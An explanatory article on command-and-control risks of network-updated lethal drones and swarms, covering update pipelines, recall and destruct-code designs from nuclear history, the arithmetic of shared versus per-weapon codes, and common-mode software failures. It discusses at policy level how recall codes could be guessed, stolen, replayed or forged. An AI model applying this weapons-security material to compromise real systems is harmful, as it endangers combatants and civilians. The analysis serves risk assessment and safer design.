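# Command-and-control risks of lethal robots that are recalled and updated over a network

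## What is a recallable, network-updated weapon?

A recallable, network-updated weapon is an armed drone, drone boat or guided munition that its owners can still control and modify after deploying it. A commander can send it orders during a mission, including an order to turn back, and engineers can change its software between missions. Pilots have flown armed drones by radio and satellite for decades, and technicians have long loaded new software into missiles. The difference in the 2020s is that tens of thousands of cheap weapons run the same programs, and one message can alter or stop a great many of them. Commanders want that power, but a single fault, stolen key or forged message can affect just as many weapons.

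A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A fleet is all the weapons that share the same software, control network or keys, whoever built them. A recall is an order, sent after launch, to break off the attack and return, land, disarm or self-destruct. A redirect sends the weapon to a different target or area. A tactical update brings new software, a new recognition model, target data or rules of behaviour to weapons already in service. Orders and reports travel over a control link, which may be a radio, satellite, cable or mobile connection.

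### One fleet, one order, one update

The Ukrainian company SkyFall makes the Shrike, a small attack drone that a pilot steers using its camera feed. On 13 July 2026, Auterion (2026), a drone software company based in Arlington and Munich, announced with SkyFall that Ukrainian forces had begun receiving 50,000 Shrikes paid for by a European NATO country. Each carries Skynode S, a small Auterion computer.

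When a pilot in this fleet marks an armoured vehicle on the screen, the mark travels by radio to the drone. Skynode S then locks on to the vehicle's image and steers the last stretch by itself, a function called terminal guidance. While the radio works, the pilot can pick another vehicle or break off the attack. If Russian jamming cuts the link after the lock, the drone flies on to the target, as designed, and the pilot can no longer recall it.

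A software update can change many drones at once. Auterion plans to enable the Shrikes to swarm, meaning to coordinate an attack among themselves, through a later software release. The release would need no new hardware and would go to drones that units already hold. It could change how 50,000 Shrikes behave until somebody replaces it, whereas the pilot's order affected one weapon for a minute or two.

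### Orders, data and software

A weapon can receive three kinds of message, which differ in how long the effects of a mistake last. Orders, such as launch, redirect, recall and disarm, control what the weapon does now. A broadcast command is an order that every weapon in a fleet or group receives and acts on. Data describe the world to the weapon's sensors and planning software. They include maps, target lists and recognition signatures, which record how a tank or a radar looks to a sensor. Software determines how the weapon works. It includes firmware, the low-level code that runs the motors and radios; autonomy code, which plans routes and attacks; and trained models, large files of numbers derived from example images and used to recognise objects.

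A bad order usually lasts until the mission ends, and bad data last until the next refresh. Bad software can go unnoticed in every unit until the faulty part runs.

The kinds of update overlap. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the US defence department wants swarms with "in-field learning", the ability to adjust confidence thresholds and classification types during a mission. A confidence threshold is the score that an object must reach before the software treats it as, say, a tank. If the threshold is lowered from 0.9 to 0.6, the weapon will identify more objects as tanks, including some tractors, even though nobody has changed the code. Settings can also change a weapon's behaviour without new code. Auterion's *AOS 3.5.13* release notes describe a list of flight settings that a customer can send from the cloud to many vehicles to keep them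 consistent. An armed force that tests new code for weeks but accepts new data on a signature alone leaves some changes to the weapon's behaviour untested.

### How an update reaches the weapon

Auterion's *Software Update*, a page in the company's public manual, describes the later steps of the update process. The earlier steps are common practice among software makers. The manual covers Skynode vehicles in general, including unarmed ones, so a combat unit may well use a more closed process.

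1. Developer. Programmers change the code, or retrain a recognition model on new images.
2. Build server. A computer at the company turns the code into a form that drones can run. Auterion packs its operating system and the flight-control firmware into a single file.
3. Signing. The maker marks the file with a signing key, a secret number that allows a drone to check that the file is genuine.
4. Distribution server. The maker puts the file where customers can fetch it. Auterion's is the Suite, which Auterion describes as a cloud service that connects to vehicles over mobile networks or other links and manages a whole fleet from a browser.
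5. Customer's server. An armed force that does not want its drones connecting to a company's cloud can copy the release to a machine of its own, test it there and choose when to pass it on.
6. Ground station. This is the laptop or tablet beside the crew. Auterion's program for it shows a notice when a new release exists and offers two choices, to download only or to download and install. If the drone is connected by radio, the program asks the crew to plug in a cable.
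7. Weapon. The drone takes the file, restarts, verifies it and installs it, which can take up to five minutes.

Steps two to four serve the whole fleet, so the distribution server is a single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. For updates, losing the server is less serious, because the drones keep flying on their old software. It is worse if the server works but sends every drone the same bad file. Many units then fail together from one shared cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

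If a crew must plug a cable into each drone to finish an update, a bad release spreads slowly, and somebody may notice the first broken drone before the hundredth is updated. Auterion's *Vehicles* also documents a fleet page for remote updates, which remove this delay. A staged rollout deliberately restores a delay by updating a few drones first and the rest only if those work.

In theory, many manufacturers can use Auterion's swarm software without one company owning everything, but Resilience Media notes that in practice whoever owns the update channel and the data flows has real leverage over them. Linus Terhorst makes the case for such shared systems in *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a small firm can build a good airframe and leave the autonomy to a common software layer, and that other factories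 can join in quickly during a war. He also reports the usual objection that a government may come to depend on one supplier. Shared software also creates a risk for control, because airframes from a dozen factories may look like a diverse force but can all have the same fault if they run the same release.

### How an order reaches the weapon

In January 2026 three armed drones struck three inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding, a National Guard site in Florida. Auterion (2026), which carried out the test with the warhead maker Kraken Kinetics, reports that a single operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drones were of three types and used a common communication system. The order passed from a person to control software, then over a control link to the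 weapons. In a well-designed system, the weapons then acknowledge the order.

Each stage can fail in its own way. Control software can send a command to the wrong group. It may also take its commands from other software that interprets what the commander wants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered in February with two companies in a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in targeting or in operating the swarm. Even so, if the software translated a spoken "hold" as "go", the swarm would receive the wrong order from a genuine commander.

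When the weapon receives a message, it has to check that the message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it (authentication), and that the sender is allowed to give it that order (authorisation).

The acknowledgement matters most for a recall. A commander who orders a strike will learn the outcome from the explosion or from a scout drone's video. A commander who orders a recall and gets no reply does not know whether the weapon is returning, missed the message, or received it and rejected it. A useful acknowledgement therefore reports that the weapon accepted the order, and later that it carried it out. Jamming can block the reply as easily as the order, so a missing reply does not show whether the order arrived. When messages stop reaching the weapon, it follows its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed in advance.

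This path also includes shared components. One control program may command every drone in an area, one satellite may carry all the links, and one set of keys may open them all. Headquarters also tend to concentrate information. At an exercise at Camp Blanding in autumn 2026, staff linked about 82 devices to one National Guard server for positions, threats and mission details, according to ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3*. Nothing in that account involves weapon orders, but it shows how easily a network can come to center on a single server.

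### Two scales

Any weapon in this field can be classified by how much a human controls the choice of target and how much anyone can communicate with the weapon after launch. The two are independent, so calling a weapon autonomous is a different criticism from calling it uncontrollable.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Reach after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | A person, before launch | None |
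| Piloted attack drone | A person, up to impact | Continuous while the control link holds |
| Munition with a wave-off function | A person; software then steers | An operator can call it off until shortly before impact |
| Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on radars | The munition, from the radar signals it detects | None in its original form |
| Self-coordinating swarm | A person sets objectives; software shares out the targets | As a group, while enough links hold |

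A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, but humans choose its target. The Harpy also cannot be recalled, and it selects which radar to attack, which makes it the clearest lethal autonomous weapon in the table. The swarm is similar to the wave-off munition when its settings require an operator to confirm each target. If the operator only draws a box on a map, the swarm is closer to the Harpy, though its link may still work.

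A weapon can also move along these scales during a single flight if its communications are jammed. The American firm Neros builds a drone, the Archer, that can fly itself to a target chosen by its operator when communications fail. It is comparable to a piloted drone while its radio works, and to a missile once jamming starts. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) puts the Pentagon's order from the firm at 14,000 drones. Distance has a similar effect. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that Ukraine fired that many at targets inside Russia in the three months to early September 2026. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km and an optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. Recalling one would require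 a link that still worked that deep in hostile airspace.

An update can change the autonomy of a whole type of weapon at once. According to the broadcaster RTVI's summary of an August 2026 Bloomberg report, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says a person must currently confirm a target found by the company's software before the drone strikes, but a system that completes the whole process without an operator is technically possible. Such a change would need little or no new hardware. Drones that left the factory under human targeting could become lethal autonomous weapons through the same update channel that delivers bug fixes.

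### Nemyx and Swarm Forge

Nemyx, which Auterion (2025) launched in September 2025, is the best-documented case of a fleet built on both paths. It runs as an application on every drone in a swarm and coordinates attack drones from different manufacturers. Any compatible drone can join through a software upgrade. In flight, the drones share their own positions and those of the targets, and organise themselves to attack in order of priority. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The operator marks the targets, and Auterion writes that in an exercise in Hawaii the drones then flew to them and attacked without further input.

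The tests so far are small. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) lists tests with 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025 and ten drones from three manufacturers in Munich that December, and quotes Meier's claim that the design supports hundreds. The live-fire test in Florida used three drones. In a demonstration on a Maryland farm, described by RTVI, the operator assigned each of five quadcopters a different part of a tank, and they struck it one after another with chalk charges. Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx* reports more than 50,000 Skynode S units in service, all able to run Nemyx. Nobody has shown a swarm of even a hundred under fire, but going from a small swarm to a very large fleet would be mostly a matter of distributing the software.

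Nemyx also has a protective mechanism that can instantly deactivate the whole swarm in an emergency, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, which cites an article in Forbes. This second-hand report leaves open whether a deactivated drone lands, falls or flies home, whether its warhead becomes safe, and who may send the command. A single command to all drones makes sense because a swarm that replaces its losses will tend to resist a partial recall. If the stop order reaches four drones out of five, the fifth may register the other four as lost and take over their targets. Because of this self-repair, which also makes the swarm hard to defeat, stopping it nearly requires a broadcast command, the command an intruder would most like to send.

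Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's programme for such systems, tests them at events called Crucible. On 16 March 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project*, for swarms of at least four small drones that can find and attack targets where communications are poor or absent, with control and autonomy software from more than one vendor. The office wants to give units tested packages of drones, software and tactics within 90 days, and wants the swarms to work in a "non-deterministic manner". Two runs from the same start may therefore unfold differently, which makes any single successful test weaker evidence about the next flight.

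DefenseScoop reports that the call also seeks decentralised control, so that a swarm survives the loss of any one system. The swarm would no longer depend on a lead drone or ground station, but the shared software would remain a single point of failure because every member runs identical code. The Pentagon also asks for minimal operator intervention under "meaningful human command". These two demands are in tension, because each intervention the designers remove is a chance for somebody to stop the attack.

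The office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the Crucible, held at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Auterion, Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin were among them. Lockheed Martin has since written that it showed offensive and defensive swarm software there. In Britain, Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, has given the British Army a test swarm of eight drones, and further trials are planned for 2026 and 2027.

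### Why armed forces want fast updates

The military case for updating weapons over a network rests on Ukraine, where a weapon can lose its advantage before normal procurement begins to respond. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress an example in written testimony in March 2024. When Ukrainian gunners first used Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets. Six weeks later, after Russian units had adapted their jamming, the rate was 6 per cent. A shell is simpler than a networked drone, and one munition does not establish a general rule, but six weeks is a fair estimate of how long a force may have to respond.

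The response to jamming has come largely in software. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, first published in April 2025, covers AI navigation programs that guide attack drones to their targets through heavy jamming. Fifteen months later, Auterion and SkyFall were shipping terminal guidance by the tens of thousands. Each side adapts to the other's latest measures, so a drone that cannot take new software falls behind. Dstl, citing Ukraine, also calls speed of adaptation crucial.

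Hardware is changing almost as quickly. An American manufacturer built a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a Pentagon competition in Michigan in November, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026). Before the Hawaii exercise, Auterion took less than a week to fit its autonomy software to an unfamiliar drone and train soldiers to use it.

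This pace creates two problems for control. Testing has to fit into the same few weeks as the programming, so the pressure to skip a staged rollout is greatest when troops at the front most need the update. The preferred response to jamming is guidance that works without a link, which makes weapons easier to update on the ground but harder to recall in the air.

Navies also have to update vehicles that may be far out at sea. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating* summarises a proposal by Randy Yamada and the retired vice admiral Roy Kitchener, two executives of the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The US Navy would keep updates in a large commercial cloud. A program that they call a device manager would run on each unmanned aircraft, boat or submarine. It would track the installed software, from mission code and maps to security patches, and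 would fetch, install and test whatever was missing with minimal human help. Technicians would load updates on to laptops and forward them over tactical radio networks to vehicles out of the cloud's reach.

Yamada and Kitchener argue that the National Security Agency's highest grade of encryption equipment, Type 1, is impractical for every vehicle in such a large force. They would instead rely on "zero trust", an approach that continually verifies each device, program and user that asks for data. The device managers would confirm that updates come from a legitimate source, cut off a captured vehicle's access to data, and flag attempts to reverse-engineer a vehicle to issue false commands.

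Booz Allen, the contractor behind this proposal, has a stake in the market through its investments in a drone maker and in a company whose software orchestrates autonomous systems. The proposal is a design, and ExecutiveBiz's account of it includes no trial results. It would remove the crew member who installs updates by cable, who is slow but is also the last person to look at an update before a weapon runs it. In *Zero Trust at Sea*, Brien Croteau of the US Naval Academy warns that strict enforcement of zero trust can disrupt mission-critical functions, and he proposes fallback modes for ships that lose their connections. The same problem applies to an armed boat that needs a distant server to confirm who its operator is. If the boat cannot reach that server, it may reject the operator's recall order along with the enemy's forgeries.

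## Why build a recall signal, and why have nuclear forces refused one?

A recall signal lets a commander call off an attack after launch. American officials and scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether nuclear missiles should have one, and the United States has never built one into an operational missile. Much of their argument also applies to networked drones, because it concerns who could learn the code and how many weapons would respond to it.

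### What a recall could prevent

A launch could be an accident. On 10 January 1984, a guidance computer in an American Minuteman III missile malfunctioned, and the crew received a message that the missile, which carried three nuclear warheads, was launching itself. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real danger, though there was already a written procedure for such a launch.

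A truck cannot stop a missile after launch. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile flew about a hundred kilometres over India, turned north-west and spent several minutes over Pakistan before crashing near Mian Channu. Pakistan scrambled its jets without knowing what the missile carried, and Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke* recounts that India said nothing. A working destruct signal would have given the Indian crew several minutes to end the flight.

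A launch can also be right when the commander orders it and become wrong while the weapon is in the air. A scout may report that the targeted column is friendly, a bus may stop beside the target, or a ceasefire may take effect. Longer flights leave more time for such changes. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to travel from the United States to Russia. A drone that cruises at 100 km/h takes two hours to reach a target 200 km away. If a ceasefire begins at noon, every such drone launched after ten is still in the air.

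Engineers have long known how to stop a missile in flight. A safety officer on a test range can destroy a stray rocket by radio. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) describes how one officer blew up the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger after the shuttle exploded, and how another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during a test. Nuclear missiles on duty carry no device for destroying them in flight, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, points out.

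In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident, it would immediately make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless. Frankel searched the archives of the US Air Force and its contractors, questioned former senior officials, and found no official study of how to keep that promise.

### Power's objection

In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff wrote to the Joint Chiefs that future radars would give false alarms, and that the country would not want to answer one with missiles "which could not be turned back". His letter, which the Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, recommends launching bombers instead, because their crews would return home unless they received an order to continue.

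General Thomas Power commanded the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles. He argued that a recall or self-destruct device "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents" to turn the weapon into a dud. The quotation comes from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, cited in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024).

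A "knowledge agent" is somebody who knows how the device works, such as a designer, a code clerk or a spy. An enemy's message cannot destroy a missile that has no receiver. Once the missile has one, some signal will destroy it, and some people must know that signal or be able to look it up. An enemy who corrupted one of them could keep the secret until war began, and the owner would discover the theft when the missiles blew up. Schlosser writes that SAC feared the Soviets might detonate all its missiles in flight. A test missile can carry the same device because an enemy gains little by destroying it. Suspicion alone might also do damage, since Soviet leaders who believed they could destroy the missiles would have less reason to fear them.

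SAC also distrusted locks that acted before launch. A former Minuteman launch officer, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, recalls that SAC quietly set the missiles' electronic locks to all zeros. In the early to mid-1970s, the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in another number. The officer says SAC worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard that might block a wartime order. An article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, argues that today's Strategic Command similarly ranks covering every target above avoiding a mistaken launch. Another of the association's articles defends the existing safeguards and quotes a description of an alert system that "prioritizes surety over speed".

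### Frankel's design

Frankel tried to meet Power's kind of objection point by point. The proposal, a "destructive action link", took its name from the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code. It has five steps:

1. Radars, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites report a launch.
2. The leaders who alone may order a launch establish that nobody authorised this one.
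3. A control centre sends a destruct code to the missile by satellite.
4. The missile checks the code and destroys itself, usually high above the Earth.
5. The owner tells the target country when and where to look.

The signal has to destroy the missile in flight, although disarming the warhead would be cheaper and simpler. The target country's radars would still show a disarmed missile coming, and its leaders might retaliate before it landed. The radio equipment would be modest. Frankel calculated that a satellite 42,000 km from the Earth's centre could send 50 codes, six times each, within ten minutes using no more than 12 watts.

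Each missile holds its own random number, 32 binary digits long, and the control centre holds a copy. If the missile receives a matching number, it destroys itself. Because the numbers are random, an enemy who learns one of them cannot use it to work out the others.

An enemy could still try to guess the code. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, and Frankel concedes that a computer might transmit them all within seconds. The missile therefore opens its receiver only briefly and accepts only enough attempts to ensure that a genuine code gets through despite interference. With n attempts and N possible codes, a guesser succeeds with probability n/N. For 100 attempts that is 100 ÷ 4,294,967,296, or about one in 43 million. Each extra binary digit halves the chance, so a designer who finds it too high can easily lengthen the code.

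Stealing a code is easier than guessing it, especially as the owner has to change the codes periodically and send the new ones to the control centre. Frankel would protect them in transit with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold and use once. The missile field compares the code with the key digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result. For example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011. The centre compares 010011 with the same key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper who has only 010011 learns nothing about the code, because every possible code would produce it under some key. However, a spy might copy the pad at either end.

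Frankel would guard against spies by dividing the codes. A spy at one missile field could learn only the codes for the missiles there. Separate centres higher up the chain of command would each store some of the codes. The owner could also split each code into pieces kept in different centres, or accept any n pieces out of m, an idea related to approval by several key holders.

Splitting a code between centres protects it from theft but makes it harder to use in an emergency. Suppose a spy has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any one centre, and each centre has a 10 per cent chance of being out of contact when the President needs it. If the President must combine two pieces from two centres, the spy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but the President cannot assemble the code 19 per cent of the time. If any two pieces out of three are enough, the spy succeeds about once in 3,400 attempts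 and the President fails only 2.8 per cent of the time.

McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, told Frankel in 1989, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel's answer was a disable code. The missile's destruct code would work in peacetime and in a crisis, but once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, they could send the disable code to switch off the destruct mechanism. Nobody could switch it back on by radio, so stolen destruct codes would then be useless.

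The disable code answers much of Power's objection, but it has two weaknesses. Someone who launched a missile without authority could make the launch unstoppable if they also held the disable code, so Frankel would keep disable codes high in the chain of command. The second weakness is that leaders who launched on warning, before the enemy's missiles had landed, would want to keep the power to abort. They would therefore hold back the disable code, and stolen destruct codes would still work.

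### One code or a thousand

Suppose that an enemy broadcasts 100 guesses and that all of 1,000 missiles in flight receive every one.

| | One code shared by 1,000 missiles | A separate random code for each missile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a guess hits something | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 43,000 |
| Missiles lost to a hit | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average number lost | 0.000023 | 0.000023 |
| Missiles lost if a spy steals one code | 1,000 | 1 |

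If each of the 1,000 missiles has its own code, a guesser is a thousand times more likely to find a valid code than if they all share one, but can destroy only one missile with it. The average loss is therefore the same. A commander would still prefer separate codes, because an armed force can absorb the loss of one missile, while losing all 1,000 would decide a war. Separate codes also reduce the average loss from theft, because a spy who steals one code can destroy one missile instead of all 1,000.

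If every missile shared one code, stopping a single mistaken launch would also reveal how to destroy the rest, because the destruct order goes out by radio, where an enemy can record it.

### When is a recall signal worth having?

A weapon that can receive a recall can obey a false one or miss a true one. Nuclear planners have long faced a similar conflict, known as the always/never dilemma, in which a weapon must always work when its owners order it to and never otherwise.

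A simple inequality puts the two errors on one scale. For a single operation, let

- p be the chance that it includes a launch the commander will want to stop;
- r be the chance that the recall gets through and the weapon obeys;
- B be the harm that a successful recall prevents;
- q be the chance that an enemy gets a false recall accepted;
- C be the loss from that false recall;
- K be the cost of the device itself, including weapons that fail because of it.

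Without a recall signal, the expected harm from unwanted launches is p × B. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × B, because some true recalls fail, and the owner also bears q × C and K. The signal is worth having when

p × r × B > q × C + K

If n weapons share a code and each is worth v to the operation, a false recall loses at least n × v. Leaving K aside, the signal is worth having only if q is below (p × r × B) ÷ (n × v). Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation has a 1 per cent chance of an unwanted launch, the signal works 80 per cent of the time, and an unwanted strike does as much harm as 50 successful attacks do good. If each weapon has its own code, the signal is worth having when q is below 40 per cent. The limit falls to 4 per cent if ten weapons share a code, and to 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500, if 1,000 do.

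Giving each weapon its own code should reduce the average loss from stolen codes, even though a fleet of a thousand weapons then has a thousand codes to steal. If every code were equally likely to leak, the average loss would be the same however the owner divided the fleet, as it is with guessing. But attackers will spend more effort on a code that stops the whole fleet, and a code stored in a thousand weapons can leak from any of them.

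For nuclear missiles, B and C are both catastrophic, and nobody has a good estimate of p or q. Looking back on the Cold War, Frankel thought an authorised launch may have been about as unlikely as an unauthorised one. An enemy gains from a false destruct order only during an authorised launch. If both kinds of launch are equally likely and a lost retaliation is as bad as a mistaken attack, those terms cancel, and the signal is worth having when r exceeds the chance that the enemy holds working codes. A system that stopped nine mistaken launches in ten would be worthwhile unless the enemy was more than 90 per cent likely to have the codes.

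Power could reasonably have replied that the chance of war may itself depend on who holds the codes, because an enemy who expects to survive retaliation is less deterred from attacking. If so, the chance of war doesn't fully cancel out, and nobody knows how much difference that makes.

### The revival and the replies

The proposal came back after the Cold War. In May 2003 David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz of the RAND Corporation presented a report on nuclear safety at a seminar hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2003). They warned that an accidental or unauthorised launch could still set off a chain of disasters. RAND briefing slides list consulting Russia on destruct-after-launch systems, then deploying one that would work in mid-flight.

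The United States did not build it. Two decades later John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, made the case for it again. They argue that officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can now protect a missile's hardware and software. They propose a one-way link, so that the missile could receive signals but never transmit, and they want it in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III.

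Controllers could reach the missile for most of its flight, during the five-minute climb and the twenty minutes or more that it coasts through space. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot ionised gas blocks radio for most of the last minute and leaves perhaps a few seconds of contact before detonation. Depending on when the order arrived, the missile could blow itself up, steer into outer space or disarm its warhead. The owner would program the codes immediately before launch, so a code stolen earlier would be useless. Disarming late in the flight would still leave the problem Frankel identified, because the target country could not see that the warhead was harmless.

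The weakest part of the case for a recall signal is the claim that the link can be secured. Strong codes give little protection if the computers that generate and store them are badly run. Borja (2020) cites an official review of American weapon systems that found poor password management and unencrypted communications, and the reviewers confirmed that they had looked at nuclear systems. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes how hackers with a remote connection to a nuclear control system might disable a deterrent or set it off by mistake. Governments have a motive to try. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter 2016) reports that American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles before launch, and a missile with a receiver would give such attackers another target. Programming the codes at the last minute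 would protect against the theft of old codes, but not against an intruder in the computer that issues new ones.

A more mundane objection is that a destruct device adds complexity. The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were extremely uncomfortable with one, mainly because it might make the weapon less reliable. They liked locks that could prevent a launch even less. Their worry about reliability deserves more weight than the fear that an enemy would guess the destruct code. A device that went off by itself on one flight in a thousand would destroy about 43,000 times as many missiles as an enemy with 100 guesses at each missile's code.

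A destruct signal could also tempt leaders to launch on warning, a policy that has long had severe critics. The National Security Archive (2019) records that Fred Iklé, a senior defence official under Ronald Reagan, decried it in the *Washington Post*, and that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, became its most persistent critic. Frankel points out that a destruct signal would give leaders about twenty more minutes to judge a warning, so an enemy would find the threat to launch on warning more believable. A president might also use the signal to "play chicken", though Frankel thought the history of the previous 40 years made that unlikely.

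A recall signal that works with probability r still lets through a fraction 1 − r of unwanted launches. The inequality shows that its benefit disappears if leaders who trust it launch on weaker evidence and unwanted launches become 1/(1 − r) times as common. That is a tenfold increase for a signal that works nine times in ten, but only a doubling for one that works half the time. Even this is too optimistic for nuclear missiles, because the other side may detect a launch and fire back before the abort.

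Some engineers prevent an enemy from sending a false order by removing the radio. On test missiles, General Atomics has flown a unit that compares the actual flight with a profile loaded before launch and destroys the missile if it goes outside set limits, according to Defense Advancement's *New Self-Destruct Technology for Hypersonic Rockets*. But the unit would not stop a missile launched by mistake at its assigned target, because that missile would follow its profile.

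### What changes for cheap drones

Power objected to adding a receiver to a missile that had none. Most attack drones already have a control link, and an enemy who can forge a recall order over that link can probably forge a redirect order too. Leaving out the recall order would therefore protect the drone very little. Power's objection still applies to munitions designed to fly without a link, such as the original Harpy.

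A false recall also does less damage to a drone than to a missile that destroys itself, because the drone can fly home and attack again the next day. The nearest nuclear precedent is Frankel's scheme for cruise missiles, which can steer throughout their flight. The missile would disarm its warhead, turn towards an uninhabited area, climb so that others could see it, and transmit a signal announcing its change of course. For a drone, C may be no more than one missed attack, although infantry who were counting on that attack to stop an armoured column could be overrun.

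The probabilities are also easier to estimate for drones than for nuclear missiles. An army that launches hundreds of drones a day can count how many its commanders wanted back and how many turned round for no good reason, whereas there is no wartime record of how often nuclear missiles need recalling. But the enemy can also test forged orders every day, and may save a stolen code for a large assault.

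Drones are much more vulnerable to capture than nuclear missiles. The missiles sit in guarded silos and submarines, while drones regularly crash in enemy-held territory. Suppose the enemy has one chance in a thousand of recovering any given drone and reading out its code. If 1,000 drones share one code, the enemy has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of obtaining it. If each drone has its own code, the enemy obtains only the codes of drones that have already crashed.

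A separate code for each weapon is easy to store. Codes of 32 bits for all 50,000 Shrikes in the Ukrainian order would fill 200 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Sending them is slower. At the 160 bits a second that Frankel assumed, a control centre would need more than three minutes to send 1,000 codes once. Modern radios are far faster, but jamming slows them, and a swarm that reassigns the targets of its missing members has to stop all at once, or the rest will take over the targets of those that stopped. A force might therefore give each small group a shared code, which would also limit the damage if a code were stolen.

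Drones that come home also need a new code after each recall. Frankel's missile is destroyed when its destruct code is used, so it hardly matters that everybody has heard the code. If a drone flew again with the same recall code, an enemy could replay a recording of it and send the drone home again.

The disable code fits conventional war badly because it suits final decisions, and conventional commanders constantly revisit theirs. A commander who switched off the recall before each assault would protect the drones from false recalls, but could not call them back if a ceasefire began or the street ahead filled with civilians.

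Drones are cheap, so a crew loses little by launching on a doubtful sighting and deciding on the way. That is sensible while the link works, but jamming is most likely to cut the link in the last stretch of the flight, when the crew can see the target best. If only half of all recalls get through, and having a recall signal leads crews to launch twice as many attacks that they will want to call off, as many unwanted attacks go ahead as would without the signal.

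## How can one fault disable a whole fleet?

An accident can disable a fleet as completely as a stolen recall code can. This danger is easy to miss because a fault shared by every weapon doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures.

### Two fleets with the same average loss

Imagine two fleets of 100 drones. In the first, each drone independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, from causes such as a cracked propeller or a worn battery. In the second, the hardware never fails, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that a software error grounds every drone.

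| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The fleet with the shared fault has the better record on most days. It has an even chance of getting through its first 69 days without a failure, while the other fleet will probably have had about 69 failures by then. A commander who judged the fleets on that record would choose the one that can lose all its robots in one morning.

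Some faults disable a single drone and others disable the whole fleet, so reliability engineers estimate what share of a drone's failures comes from causes common to all of them. If a drone fails 1 per cent of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing the whole fleet is one in 1,000. Better propellers would reduce the loss of individual drones but would not change that chance.

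Frequent updates raise the risk that one fault will disable a whole fleet. If each release has a 1 per cent chance of carrying such a fault, a force that updates once a year runs a 1 per cent risk over the year, and one that updates every week runs a 41 per cent risk.

### When the satellite network goes down

In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, caused the US Navy to lose contact with about two dozen drone boats off the California coast. The boats drifted and the test stopped for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Military Times, bases this account on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

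Starlink had a global outage on 18 August, its second within a month according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (Combs, 2025, *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems*). SpaceX had not explained the outage when it-daily published *Starlink down* (2025) that day.

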